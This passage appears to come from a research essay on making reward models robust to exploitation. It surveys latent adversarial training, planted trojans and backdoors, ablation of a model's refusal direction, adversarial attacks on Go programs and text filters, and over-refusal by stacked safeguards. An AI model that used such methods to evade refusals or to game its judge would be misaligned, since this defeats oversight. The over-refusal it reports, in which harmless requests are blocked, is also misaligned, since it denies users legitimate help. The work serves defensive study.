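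The main advantage of this method is that developers don't need to know the exploits in advance. It probably saves less compute than it might seem. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used nine times as many passes through the model as ordinary training. At that ratio, the judge that took Bukharin and colleagues 32 GPU hours to train would take 288, compared with 224 for one round of Adv-RM.

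### Gains and losses on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues compared disturbing a model's internal activations with disturbing its input. For text, they treated the word embeddings as the input. They first planted trojans in each model by mixing a few corrupted examples into its training data, so that a particular trigger would cause a wrong output. They then trained the model further on clean data with one kind of disturbance, and tested it on the trojans and on attacks not included in the training.

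They scored each method by the area under the curve that plots accuracy on ordinary data against robustness. For an image classifier, the latent method improved this area by 68% more than input disturbances did, both on unseen attacks and on trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. On the task closest to judging, which was deciding whether a passage describes someone being injured, the advantage was 1.1% on adversarial passages written by people and 1.0% on trojans. Most of the evidence for a large gain therefore comes from images.

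The third task was to make a 7-billion-parameter chat model forget undesirable text and trojans. The latent method removed trojans better than input perturbations did with one training dataset, but worse with another, even though the trojans were the same.

Some of the training made models less robust. Training the image classifier against small pixel changes usually left it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In the chat model, all the methods, including the latent one, sometimes strengthened the trojans, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. A judge hardened in this way could likewise resist every exploit in the developers' tests while becoming more vulnerable to one they had not thought of.

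Casper and colleagues found that perturbing latent activations gave less predictable results than perturbing inputs. The results depended heavily on which layer was perturbed, and they had no principled way to choose ε. The best layers in the two language models were the third of 24 and the fourth of 32. This somewhat weakens the argument from abstraction, since early layers are presumably still close to the words themselves.

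### Aiming at a known failure

The inner search can also target a particular wrong output instead of any wrong output. Sheshadri and colleagues took prompts paired with a harmless and a harmful answer, searched for activation perturbations that made a chat model favor the harmful answer, and trained the model to give the harmless one anyway. They perturbed four layers spaced evenly through the network.

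After an 8-billion-parameter model received ordinary refusal training, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request still succeeded 14.3% of the time. Adding perturbations to the model's embeddings and latent activations during training cut this to 3.3%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still find prompts that got past its refusals.

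Their experiment on backdoors is closer to training a judge, because it used preference pairs. The five models behaved harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. The researchers did not use the keywords in training. They searched for disturbances that reversed the preference in each pair, then trained the model to prefer the harmless answer despite them. On four of the models, the average score from a separate reward model with the keyword present was between −12.9 and −4.6 at first, between −8.7 and −1.3 after ordinary preference training, and between 0.0 and 2.8 after training with disturbances. On the fifth, ordinary preference training strengthened the backdoor.

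On chat models, the method did about as well without a target as with one against some attacks, and much worse against others. For a reward model trained on pairs, targeted and untargeted perturbations are the same, because making the judge as wrong as possible about "A over B" and making it as confident as possible in "B over A" both mean minimizing P, the probability it assigns to "A over B".

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how long a repair lasts. They trained models to forget some knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained each one repeatedly on just two examples of the removed material. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average, or 59.9% if the earlier training had perturbed the models' internal activations. Later rounds of retraining might undo a judge's repairs in the same way, and training on perturbed activations would probably slow the loss without preventing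 it.

### What the method does to a model's representation

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with untargeted disturbances at its fourth layer. Earlier work had found that chat models represent the decision to refuse mostly along one direction in their activations, so deleting this direction makes them comply. In the model trained with disturbances at its fourth layer, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% in a model trained with disturbed embeddings. Abbas and colleagues had expected the training to spread refusal over many directions.

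They then deleted the refusal direction computed from each model's own activations. The latent-trained model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the latent-trained and original models overlap, so latent training didn't clearly make the model weaker than the original, but the latent-trained model was clearly weaker than the embedding-trained one. Deleting the latent-trained model's direction also reduced refusals the most in all three models.

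This is not a direct threat to a value judge, because a policy can only write text and cannot delete parts of its judge. But it suggests that latent training can make a model's representation of a distinction cleaner without making the distinction harder to remove. The study covered one model and one kind of attack.

### Classifiers and reward models

No published study appears to have trained a reward model to withstand perturbed activations in its deeper layers, so whether this training works for judges is untested. The closest evidence comes from classifiers and from reward models with perturbed word embeddings.

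In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) built classifiers with the same kind of final scoring layer as a reward model. In their main test, the classifiers decided whether a film review was positive. The attack searched for a meaningless string to add to the end of the review that would reverse the classifier's decision.

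| Classifier | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, disturbed embeddings | Attack success, disturbed deeper layers | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, disturbed deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 97% | 8% | 2% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 99% | 35% | 10% | 100% | 95% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 97% | 19% | 14% | 97% | 96% |

Training on strings found by an actual text search used 22 times as much compute per step, and the largest classifier was still fooled 58% of the time afterward. This is the best evidence that training without exploits can beat training on them. But the task is easier than judging values in one respect, because adding nonsense to a favorable review doesn't make it unfavorable.

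The results on reward models are much weaker. Tamber and colleagues combined several methods, including a single search step on the word embeddings, which they also tested alone. At medium strength, it reduced the success rate of word swaps guided by the judge's weights only from 95.3% to 92.7%, and raised the average number of edits from 94 to 123. Training on the swaps themselves reduced the success rate to 68.3% and raised the edits to 258. Perturbing the embeddings left accuracy on ordinary pairs at 63.3%. A longer search at deeper layers might do better, as it did for He and colleagues' classifiers. Tamber and colleagues' gains in trained policies came from the combined methods, so they don't show what the perturbations contributed.

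### Disturbances that change the right answer

The method assumes that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. People can check this for images, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can look at perturbed activations and tell which outcome they now represent. Nearby activations may represent outcomes of very different value.

Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether the people affected agreed to what happened. The judge's activations for the two are 0.6 apart, and ε is 0.4. The search can then move each outcome 0.3 towards the other, which makes their activations identical. The judge has to score them equally, so the loss for the pair cannot fall below 0.69, the value for a coin flip. If the score is a weighted sum of activations, any weight on the difference between the two outcomes raises the worst-case loss further, so this pair trains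 the judge to ignore consent. The same thing happens to any two outcomes whose activations are less than 2ε apart. In practice, the ordinary loss and the other pairs would preserve part of the distinction.

This is the same pressure that removed the weight from the second activation in the earlier example. It helps when a small difference in activations is a quirk that a policy could exploit, and hurts when people would care about that difference on reflection. The training cannot distinguish the two cases. Even if it erases important distinctions, average accuracy may change little, because few test pairs are likely to depend on them.

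Developers could measure the distances between the judge's activations for outcomes that people value very differently, and keep ε below half the smallest distance. That requires reliable labels for the hardest pairs, where idealized approval is most uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's activations. A judge trained that way would be less likely to confuse one answer with another, but its exploits are in the answers, whose activations this training leaves unperturbed.

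Another option is to change the text without changing its meaning, so that people can check the label. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies changes of this kind that reverse a reward model's preference. But training on them seems to give little protection against other attacks. When Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, swaps guided by the judge's weights still succeeded 94.0% of the time.

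### Disturbances that no text produces

Many perturbed activations correspond to no possible input. Casper and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a search not limited to real inputs may cover failures that developers would miss. To limit the search, they clipped each perturbed activation to the range found in the unperturbed batch. But activations that are each within their normal range can still form a combination that no text would produce. A judge trained on such combinations uses some of its capacity on threats that cannot occur, which may be one reason He and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy.

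The search can also miss threats that do occur, because it explores a small region around ordinary answers, whereas Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimization to outputs unlike the judge's training data. Results from He and colleagues show that the protection can extend to some very unusual text, but their attacks added a short string to an ordinary review, and a policy can rewrite the whole answer. Increasing ε would cover more of these unusual outputs but would also merge more outcomes that the judge should distinguish.

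Experiments could test whether any value of ε avoids both problems. Researchers could train several reward models that differ only in ε, train a policy against each one well past the point where the gold score usually peaks, and track that score. They would also need closely matched pairs with very different true scores, to see how many of those pairs each judge could no longer tell apart.

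## Longer records: image classifiers, Go programs and text filters

Most experiments on judges stop after a few rounds of attack and repair. Researchers have attacked and repaired image classifiers for about a decade, and some Go programs and text filters have also gone through repeated rounds. In these fields, the system under attack corresponds to the judge and the attacker to the policy.

### Image classifiers

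A change too small for most people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each color value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

The standard defense comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. During training, a search finds the most damaging change to each picture within the limit, and the classifier learns to label the changed picture correctly. The search, called projected gradient descent, works like the inner search in latent adversarial training but changes pixels instead of activations. Madry and colleagues expected a classifier trained this way to resist every attack that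 relies only on gradients, as nearly all attacks did at the time.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests such defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the latest figures for 98 classifiers from the leaderboard.

| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy | Correct labels that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
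| Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 51% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 72% |
| Best in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 80% |

Years of work have made exploits much rarer, but the attack still changes one in five of the labels that the best classifier gets right. Progress has also slowed. All 98 classifiers date from 2018 to 2024, so the record has apparently stood for about two years, though researchers may have moved on to other problems. The best classifier uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after adversarial training that blocks small variations in each internal feature around its average.

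In late 2020, four published defenses on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy below 2%, presumably because their designers had tested them against weaker attacks. The leaderboard's figures may still be too high, because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defense. The tests of Bukharin and colleagues' retrained judges have a similar gap, because the only dedicated attack on the judges was the one used to train them.

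Some of the remaining error may come from the attacked images rather than the classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% robust accuracy and estimated that gains from more compute and better data would level off below 100%. When the researchers showed people the attacked images that their best network got wrong, the people mislabeled many of them too. The attack had changed what those images appeared to show, so the original label was no longer clearly right. Perturbing a judge's activations has the same problem, but with images, people can look at the altered input.

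More adversarial training can also make a classifier less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), a classifier's error rate on new pictures under attack was lowest, at 43.2%, soon after the researchers first lowered the learning rate. By the end of training, it had risen to 51.4%. Stopping at the best point worked as well as a more elaborate defense from 2019. Similarly, Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs to a judge's data made the trained policy worse. A developer who retrains a judge on exploits therefore needs a set of exploits kept out of training to decide when to stop.

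Adversarial training protects best against the kind and size of change used in training. Madry and colleagues' classifier of handwritten digits was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining it failed at every limit tried above 0.3, up to 1.0, where the distortion is easy to see. Attacks can also limit the total change to a picture instead of the largest change to any one pixel. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard classifiers under several such limits and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between the limits. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defenses by their average and worst results over many kinds of attack, which is closer to what a value judge needs.

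The image record mostly concerns tiny changes to an input whose meaning stays the same, whereas a policy can rewrite its whole answer.

### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began attacking it, plays far better than any person. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a search uses both to look ahead. The estimate has a similar role to a judge's score. An opponent can exploit it by steering the game towards positions that the network overrates. The rules determine who wins.

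*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used for KataGo, they won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Yet these opponents lose to amateurs. They win by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it misjudges how safe the ring is. Human experts can use the same strategy, and it works on other superhuman Go programs.

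KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of this "cyclic" attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defense and two others by training new attackers against the repaired programs. They measured search in visits per move and estimated that KataGo needs only 64 to play at a superhuman level.

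| Program under attack | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same program | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo in May 2024, also trained on positions from the two attackers above | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
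| Program hardened over nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same program | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Program with a different kind of network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attackers' compute includes the training of any earlier attacker they started from.

### The first defense: adding positions from known attacks

After training on cyclic positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. They also trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and this one found a different weakness. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

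The developer added positions from both attackers in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games after 293 GPU-days of additional training. KataGo's own training had taken about 41,500 GPU-days. The previous cyclic attacker had needed 1,098, but they attribute the difference to its longer training schedule and bad luck, not to KataGo becoming easier to attack.

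The repairs worked against the attacks that prompted them, but each new attacker found another attack, usually a variant of the same trick. There is no sign that the second repair made the next attack harder to find.

### The second defense: nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training the program and training the attacker for nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then resumed training against the improved program.

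Given at least 16 visits per move, each version of the program generally beat every earlier attacker. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the games from all previous rounds stayed in the training data. The program still lost to new attackers, so defending against old exploits does not by itself prevent new ones.

The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they were trained to beat. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, could beat every earlier version of the program, even when that version searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck in poor strategies. A developer who stopped after round eight might have concluded that the process had converged and the program was close to safe.

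The separately trained attacker had no access to the intermediate programs. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds made some exploits harder to use. The ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Its whole chain of training took about 7,300 GPU-days, compared with 2,200 for the original attacker, which won 97% at 4,096 visits. Hardening therefore seems to have increased the compute needed for a reliable attack several-fold, at least for the training methods that Tseng and colleagues tried.

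The hardened program was also weaker than the KataGo version it had started from, losing 66% of the games between them. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

All the attackers in the series used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and the variants about equally easy to stop, but the program had to learn to stop each variant largely separately. Exploits that people see as one class may therefore need many patches, because the system being repaired does not represent them as one class.

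### The third defense: a different kind of network

The cyclic attack works on many Go programs, so KataGo's developer had suggested that the cause might be their convolutional networks, which combine local patterns on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human strength at 32,768 visits, and they estimate that it is superhuman with more search.

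A cyclic attacker still beat the new Go program in 78% of games. The program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, less than the attacker's total, which included about 410 GPU-days of further training on top of the original attacker. The original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks did not cause the weakness, and suspect self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does. This suggests that changing a value judge's model may not remove errors that come from how developers train it.

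Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats it at a given rate. Experiments can only give an upper limit on this figure, because an attack that needs less compute may exist. Developers could measure a judge's robustness in the same way, as the least compute needed to train a policy whose outputs the judge overrates by a given amount.

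The Go results support the view that new exploits appear elsewhere when old ones are fixed, although they take more effort to find after hardening. The results don't show that this process is endless. Stopping any fixed attack took little effort, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough attacks might fully protect a Go program. They suggest finding attacks faster, for example through latent adversarial training. They also suggest training against varied opponents or updating the program while an attacker is still learning.

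### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research studied a task closer to judging text. They wanted a system that would continue a story without describing an injury to any character. A language model wrote a sentence to follow a three-sentence excerpt, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury. An exploit was a sentence that described an injury but that the classifier passed as safe.

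The attacks and retraining took place over three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased successful examples, which gave 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements. People labeled every example, and each new classifier trained on everything collected so far, with the total amount of data held constant.

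| Contractors' average time to find an exploit | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Three rounds roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. But a better tool almost canceled the gain. Contractors using it could fool the hardened classifier in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the original classifier without the tool. A judge's measured robustness also depends on the attacker's methods, which can improve between rounds.

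Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that retraining created few new weaknesses. The final classifier also resisted most examples found against those versions. The set of exploits therefore seems to have shrunk, although plenty remained after three rounds.

Random sampling could not detect the improvement. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 had injurious continuations, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of them. The low miss rate came largely from a strict cutoff, which also rejected about a quarter of the safe continuations. Contractors attacked the classifiers at a much looser cutoff, so the time they took does not show how hard it would be to get past the filter at the strict cutoff the researchers would use.

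One researcher judged ten exploits against each classifier, without knowing which classifier each exploit had fooled, and found those against the hardened versions somewhat less severe. The paper treats this result cautiously. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found more explicit injuries than the contractors had. The contractors' habits had limited what training could fix, much as the generator's limited range of errors did in Juneja and colleagues' experiment with mathematical steps.

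### How attack and defense costs scale

These records don't settle whether larger models would favor the defender. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on six tasks. Two of the tasks came from human comparisons of how helpful or harmless answers were, the kind of data used to train reward models. The main attack added ten tokens, chosen by a gradient-guided search, to the end of the text.

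Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, one model had more than 50 times as many parameters as another but was easier to fool. In the newer of the two model families, larger models were more robust on the harmlessness comparisons, but not clearly so on the helpfulness ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measured the compute needed to break chat models of three sizes, also found that the benefits of size depended on the attack.

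Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool, then trained on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

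Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more. At every model size they studied, when the defender's compute doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much for each doubling, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker only 58 times as much. To hold the attacker to the same success rate, the defender therefore has to increase compute faster than the attacker does, at least with this method of finding attacks.

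However, when the same compute was used for defense, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defense could eventually take less compute than attack, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested. They also note that methods such as latent adversarial training, which find attacked examples with less compute, might help the defender.

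Protection transferred only to attacks similar enough to those used in training. Training against the strong attack also protected models against a weaker one. When the researchers moved the added text from the end to about 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models had little protection against a kind of word swap left out of their training.

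### What carries over to value judges

The clearest advantage these fields have over value judging is reliable labels. In Go, the rules decide the winner. Most attacked images still have an obvious label, though people misread some of them too. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries partly because non-experts could recognize them, and a third person settled disagreements over contractors' rewritten examples. Retraining therefore used mostly correct labels, but systems still failed because their repairs did not generalize or their developers' attacks did not search widely enough. A value judge would have the same problems, and its labels may also be wrong, so hardening one would probably be more difficult than these records suggest.

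In other respects, these records may make the prospects for value judges look worse than they are. The Go attackers had no goal except beating a frozen program, and nothing penalized them for playing strangely. A value judge only has to withstand the policies that developers train against it, and developers can limit how far that training goes.

The balance of compute may still be unfavorable to the judge. In most of the Go experiments, attackers succeeded with between 5% and 26% of the compute used to train the program. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment, training a policy took six times as much compute as training its judge. That ratio leaves out the pretraining of the judge's underlying language model, so it overstates the policy's advantage. But pretraining teaches a judge little about the specific errors a policy will exploit, and the policy also starts from a pretrained model.

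## Rejection of good outcomes the judge has not seen

Hardening is meant to make a judge give low scores to exploits, but it can also lower the scores of outcomes that people would approve of and that look unlike the judge's training data. Developers can easily miss this error. They may notice an exploit, because it is a bad output with a high score, but a policy soon stops producing whatever the judge rejects, so nobody sees the good outcomes it might have proposed.

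### Whether robustness must reduce accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and hard to fool. In its toy data, each input has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. The weak features are random numbers that average slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. With 10,000 weak features, averages of 0.03 and −0.03 are enough for the sign of the features' mean to match the label more than 99% of the time, even though the sign of any one feature matches it only about 51% of the time.

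An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. But the attacker can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the weak features then falls from over 99% to under 1%.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, and the classifier makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it gets at most a fifth of the misleading cases wrong. In the other four-fifths, it must follow the weak features against the strong one. Under attack, the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature look just like those misleading cases. The classifier follows the weak features at least four times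 in five, and is now wrong to do so. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (It can do better on the remaining 5% only by using up errors that would have gained more elsewhere.) If p is the strong feature's reliability and δ the classifier's ordinary error rate, the general limit is

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can be at most 76% accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training leads a simple linear classifier to use only that feature.

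All the remaining errors are on inputs with a misleading strong feature. For a value judge, the strong feature might be how closely an outcome resembles ones people have already approved. A hardened judge that relied on it would reject good outcomes of an unfamiliar kind, even if many small signs showed they were good. Extra data would not help in the toy problem, because the limit holds even for a classifier with complete knowledge of the data.

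Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real classes are usually well separated. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one color value. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack limit is 0.031. In three other image collections, the smallest distance was also at least three times the limit, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

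They prove that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate against all attacks of size up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, which works because an attack of size r leaves the input within r of its own class and at least r away from any other. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the attack limit. The toy data do not meet this condition, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value, so the classes overlap.

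The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but training did not find it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained in the ordinary way had 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained network had 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, so they attribute much of the drop in accuracy to poor generalization. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

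Later work supports both sides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's figures is ten points more accurate before an attack than Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, though the best ordinary classifiers are now close to 100% accurate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, which is also its estimate for people.

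However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. Its classes follow normal distributions, so they overlap, as in Tsipras and colleagues' data. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the main question for a value judge is whether good and bad outcomes overlap in the features it uses.

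Whether hardening makes a judge reject good outcomes may depend on the kind of exploit. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes work by Stutz and colleagues, who disputed the conflict between robustness and accuracy by distinguishing attacked images that still look like natural data from those that do not. Meaningless text is like the second group, and a judge can reject it without losing anything good. Hardening is more likely to cause wrong rejections among coherent but unusual proposals, because some of them are good.

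### How a judge learns that strange means bad

Adv-RM, the retraining method that uses a dedicated attacker, labels a high-scoring answer as bad if a second judge strongly disagrees with the score. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by arguing that unfamiliar answers differ from the expert answers in the training data and are therefore "likely to be low quality". Their evidence comes from an attacker they trained to earn low scores from the second judge, so we can learn little from it about unfamiliar answers in general.

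Some of the labels may also be wrong. In about one in five of the attacks on the largest judge, people preferred the attacker's answer or considered the two answers similar. If the retraining pairs were like these, the same share of their labels would lack human support.

A simple calculation shows what such labels can teach. Suppose a judge has a feature that equals 1 for unfamiliar answers and 0 for ordinary ones, and that its other features cancel out across the training pairs. If people prefer the unfamiliar answer in a fraction q of the pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the feature's weight is

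w = ln(q / (1 − q)).

At q = 50%, the weight is zero. At q = 5%, it is −2.9, and a policy trained with a KL penalty of λ = 1 would then produce unfamiliar outcomes, including good ones, 19 times less often relative to ordinary ones. Adv-RM labels its attack pairs with q = 0, where the loss has no minimum and the weight keeps falling until training stops. The effect should be weaker in a real judge, which has many other features and trains mostly on ordinary pairs.

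Uncertainty penalties have a similar effect without retraining, because the penalty is the same whether the judges disagree about an exploit or a good idea.

Unfamiliar outputs are often bad, as Yu and colleagues' results on difficult reasoning problems suggest. Whether familiarity is a good guide to quality on other tasks depends on how many of the unfamiliar outputs are good.

### What the trade costs at different base rates

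Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 novel outcomes that score highly, and 50 of them are good. On closer examination, the original judge passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, while a hardened judge passes 40% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones.

| Judge | Good outcomes approved | Bad outcomes approved | Share of approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
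| Hardened | 20 of 50 | about 10 of 950 | 68% |

The hardened judge rejects most of the good outcomes, but its approvals are much more trustworthy. It gives up 20 good outcomes to avoid about 85 bad ones. If a good outcome is worth g more than the familiar alternative, and a bad one does harm h, then at this base rate hardening is worthwhile when 85h is greater than 20g, or when h is more than about 0.23g.

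The result changes if good outcomes are common. If 500 of the 1,000 were good, the hardened judge would give up 200 good outcomes to avoid 45 bad ones. For hardening to be worthwhile, the harm from a bad outcome would have to be more than 4.4 times the value of a good one. If b is the share of good outcomes, the threshold for h/g at these pass rates is about 4.4 × b/(1 − b).

Developers should also compare hardening with raising the judge's cutoff. If the original judge's scores for good and bad outcomes follow normal distributions with equal spread, a cutoff that accepts 1% of the bad outcomes would accept 42% of the good ones. That is slightly better than the hardened judge in the example, so retraining would have gained nothing on these outcomes. But a stricter cutoff may do little against a policy that searches for exploits, because the exploits it finds can score far above any cutoff.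 Hardening can help there by lowering their scores.

Strict judges make most sense when a bad outcome would be irreversible and a rejected good one can be reconsidered later. But training against a judge also changes what the policy proposes. In the example, novel proposals pass 13.5% of the time under the original judge and about 3% under the hardened one. If the policy cannot predict which of its novel proposals are good, training against the hardened judge will discourage all of them more strongly, and the policy may soon produce none to reconsider.

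This loss could be especially serious for a value judge. People who were better informed might approve of outcomes quite unlike those they approve of today. A judge that treats unfamiliar outcomes as bad would tend to reject them, even though these are the cases where idealized approval differs most from present opinion.

### Over-refusal in hardened filters

Most measurements of over-rejection are of defenses that stop chatbots from answering harmful requests. Researchers test these defenses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in the XSTest benchmark. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defenses refused these more often than ordinary requests, and that rule-based checks performed worst, especially on ambiguous requests.

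Ordinary tests can miss the problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defenses refused under 1% of requests on average across benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points from the undefended model's 12%. A detector that combined information from the request and the response raised it by only about 3 points.

Adv-RM's overall score on RewardBench rose slightly, and its accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions rose, but its accuracy on easier chat questions fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. None of these categories specifically tests whether a judge recognizes good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

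Stacking defenses makes over-refusal much worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defenses on 100 harmless requests matched to harmful ones. The refusal rate on the harmless requests was 8% with no defense, between 8% and 39% with a single defense, and 83% with the defenses combined. One defense, a prompt that encouraged the chatbot to refuse, blocked none of the harmful requests but raised refusals of harmless ones to 39%. Taking the minimum score from a panel of judges carries the same risk.

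Hardening does not always lead to more rejection of good outcomes. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that additional safety training substantially increased over-refusal, while training models to identify the intent behind a request reduced it below the original model's rate. The Auditor that Beigi and colleagues added to a judge wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine high-scoring answers, but those answers were not chosen for being unusual.

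### Judges and originality

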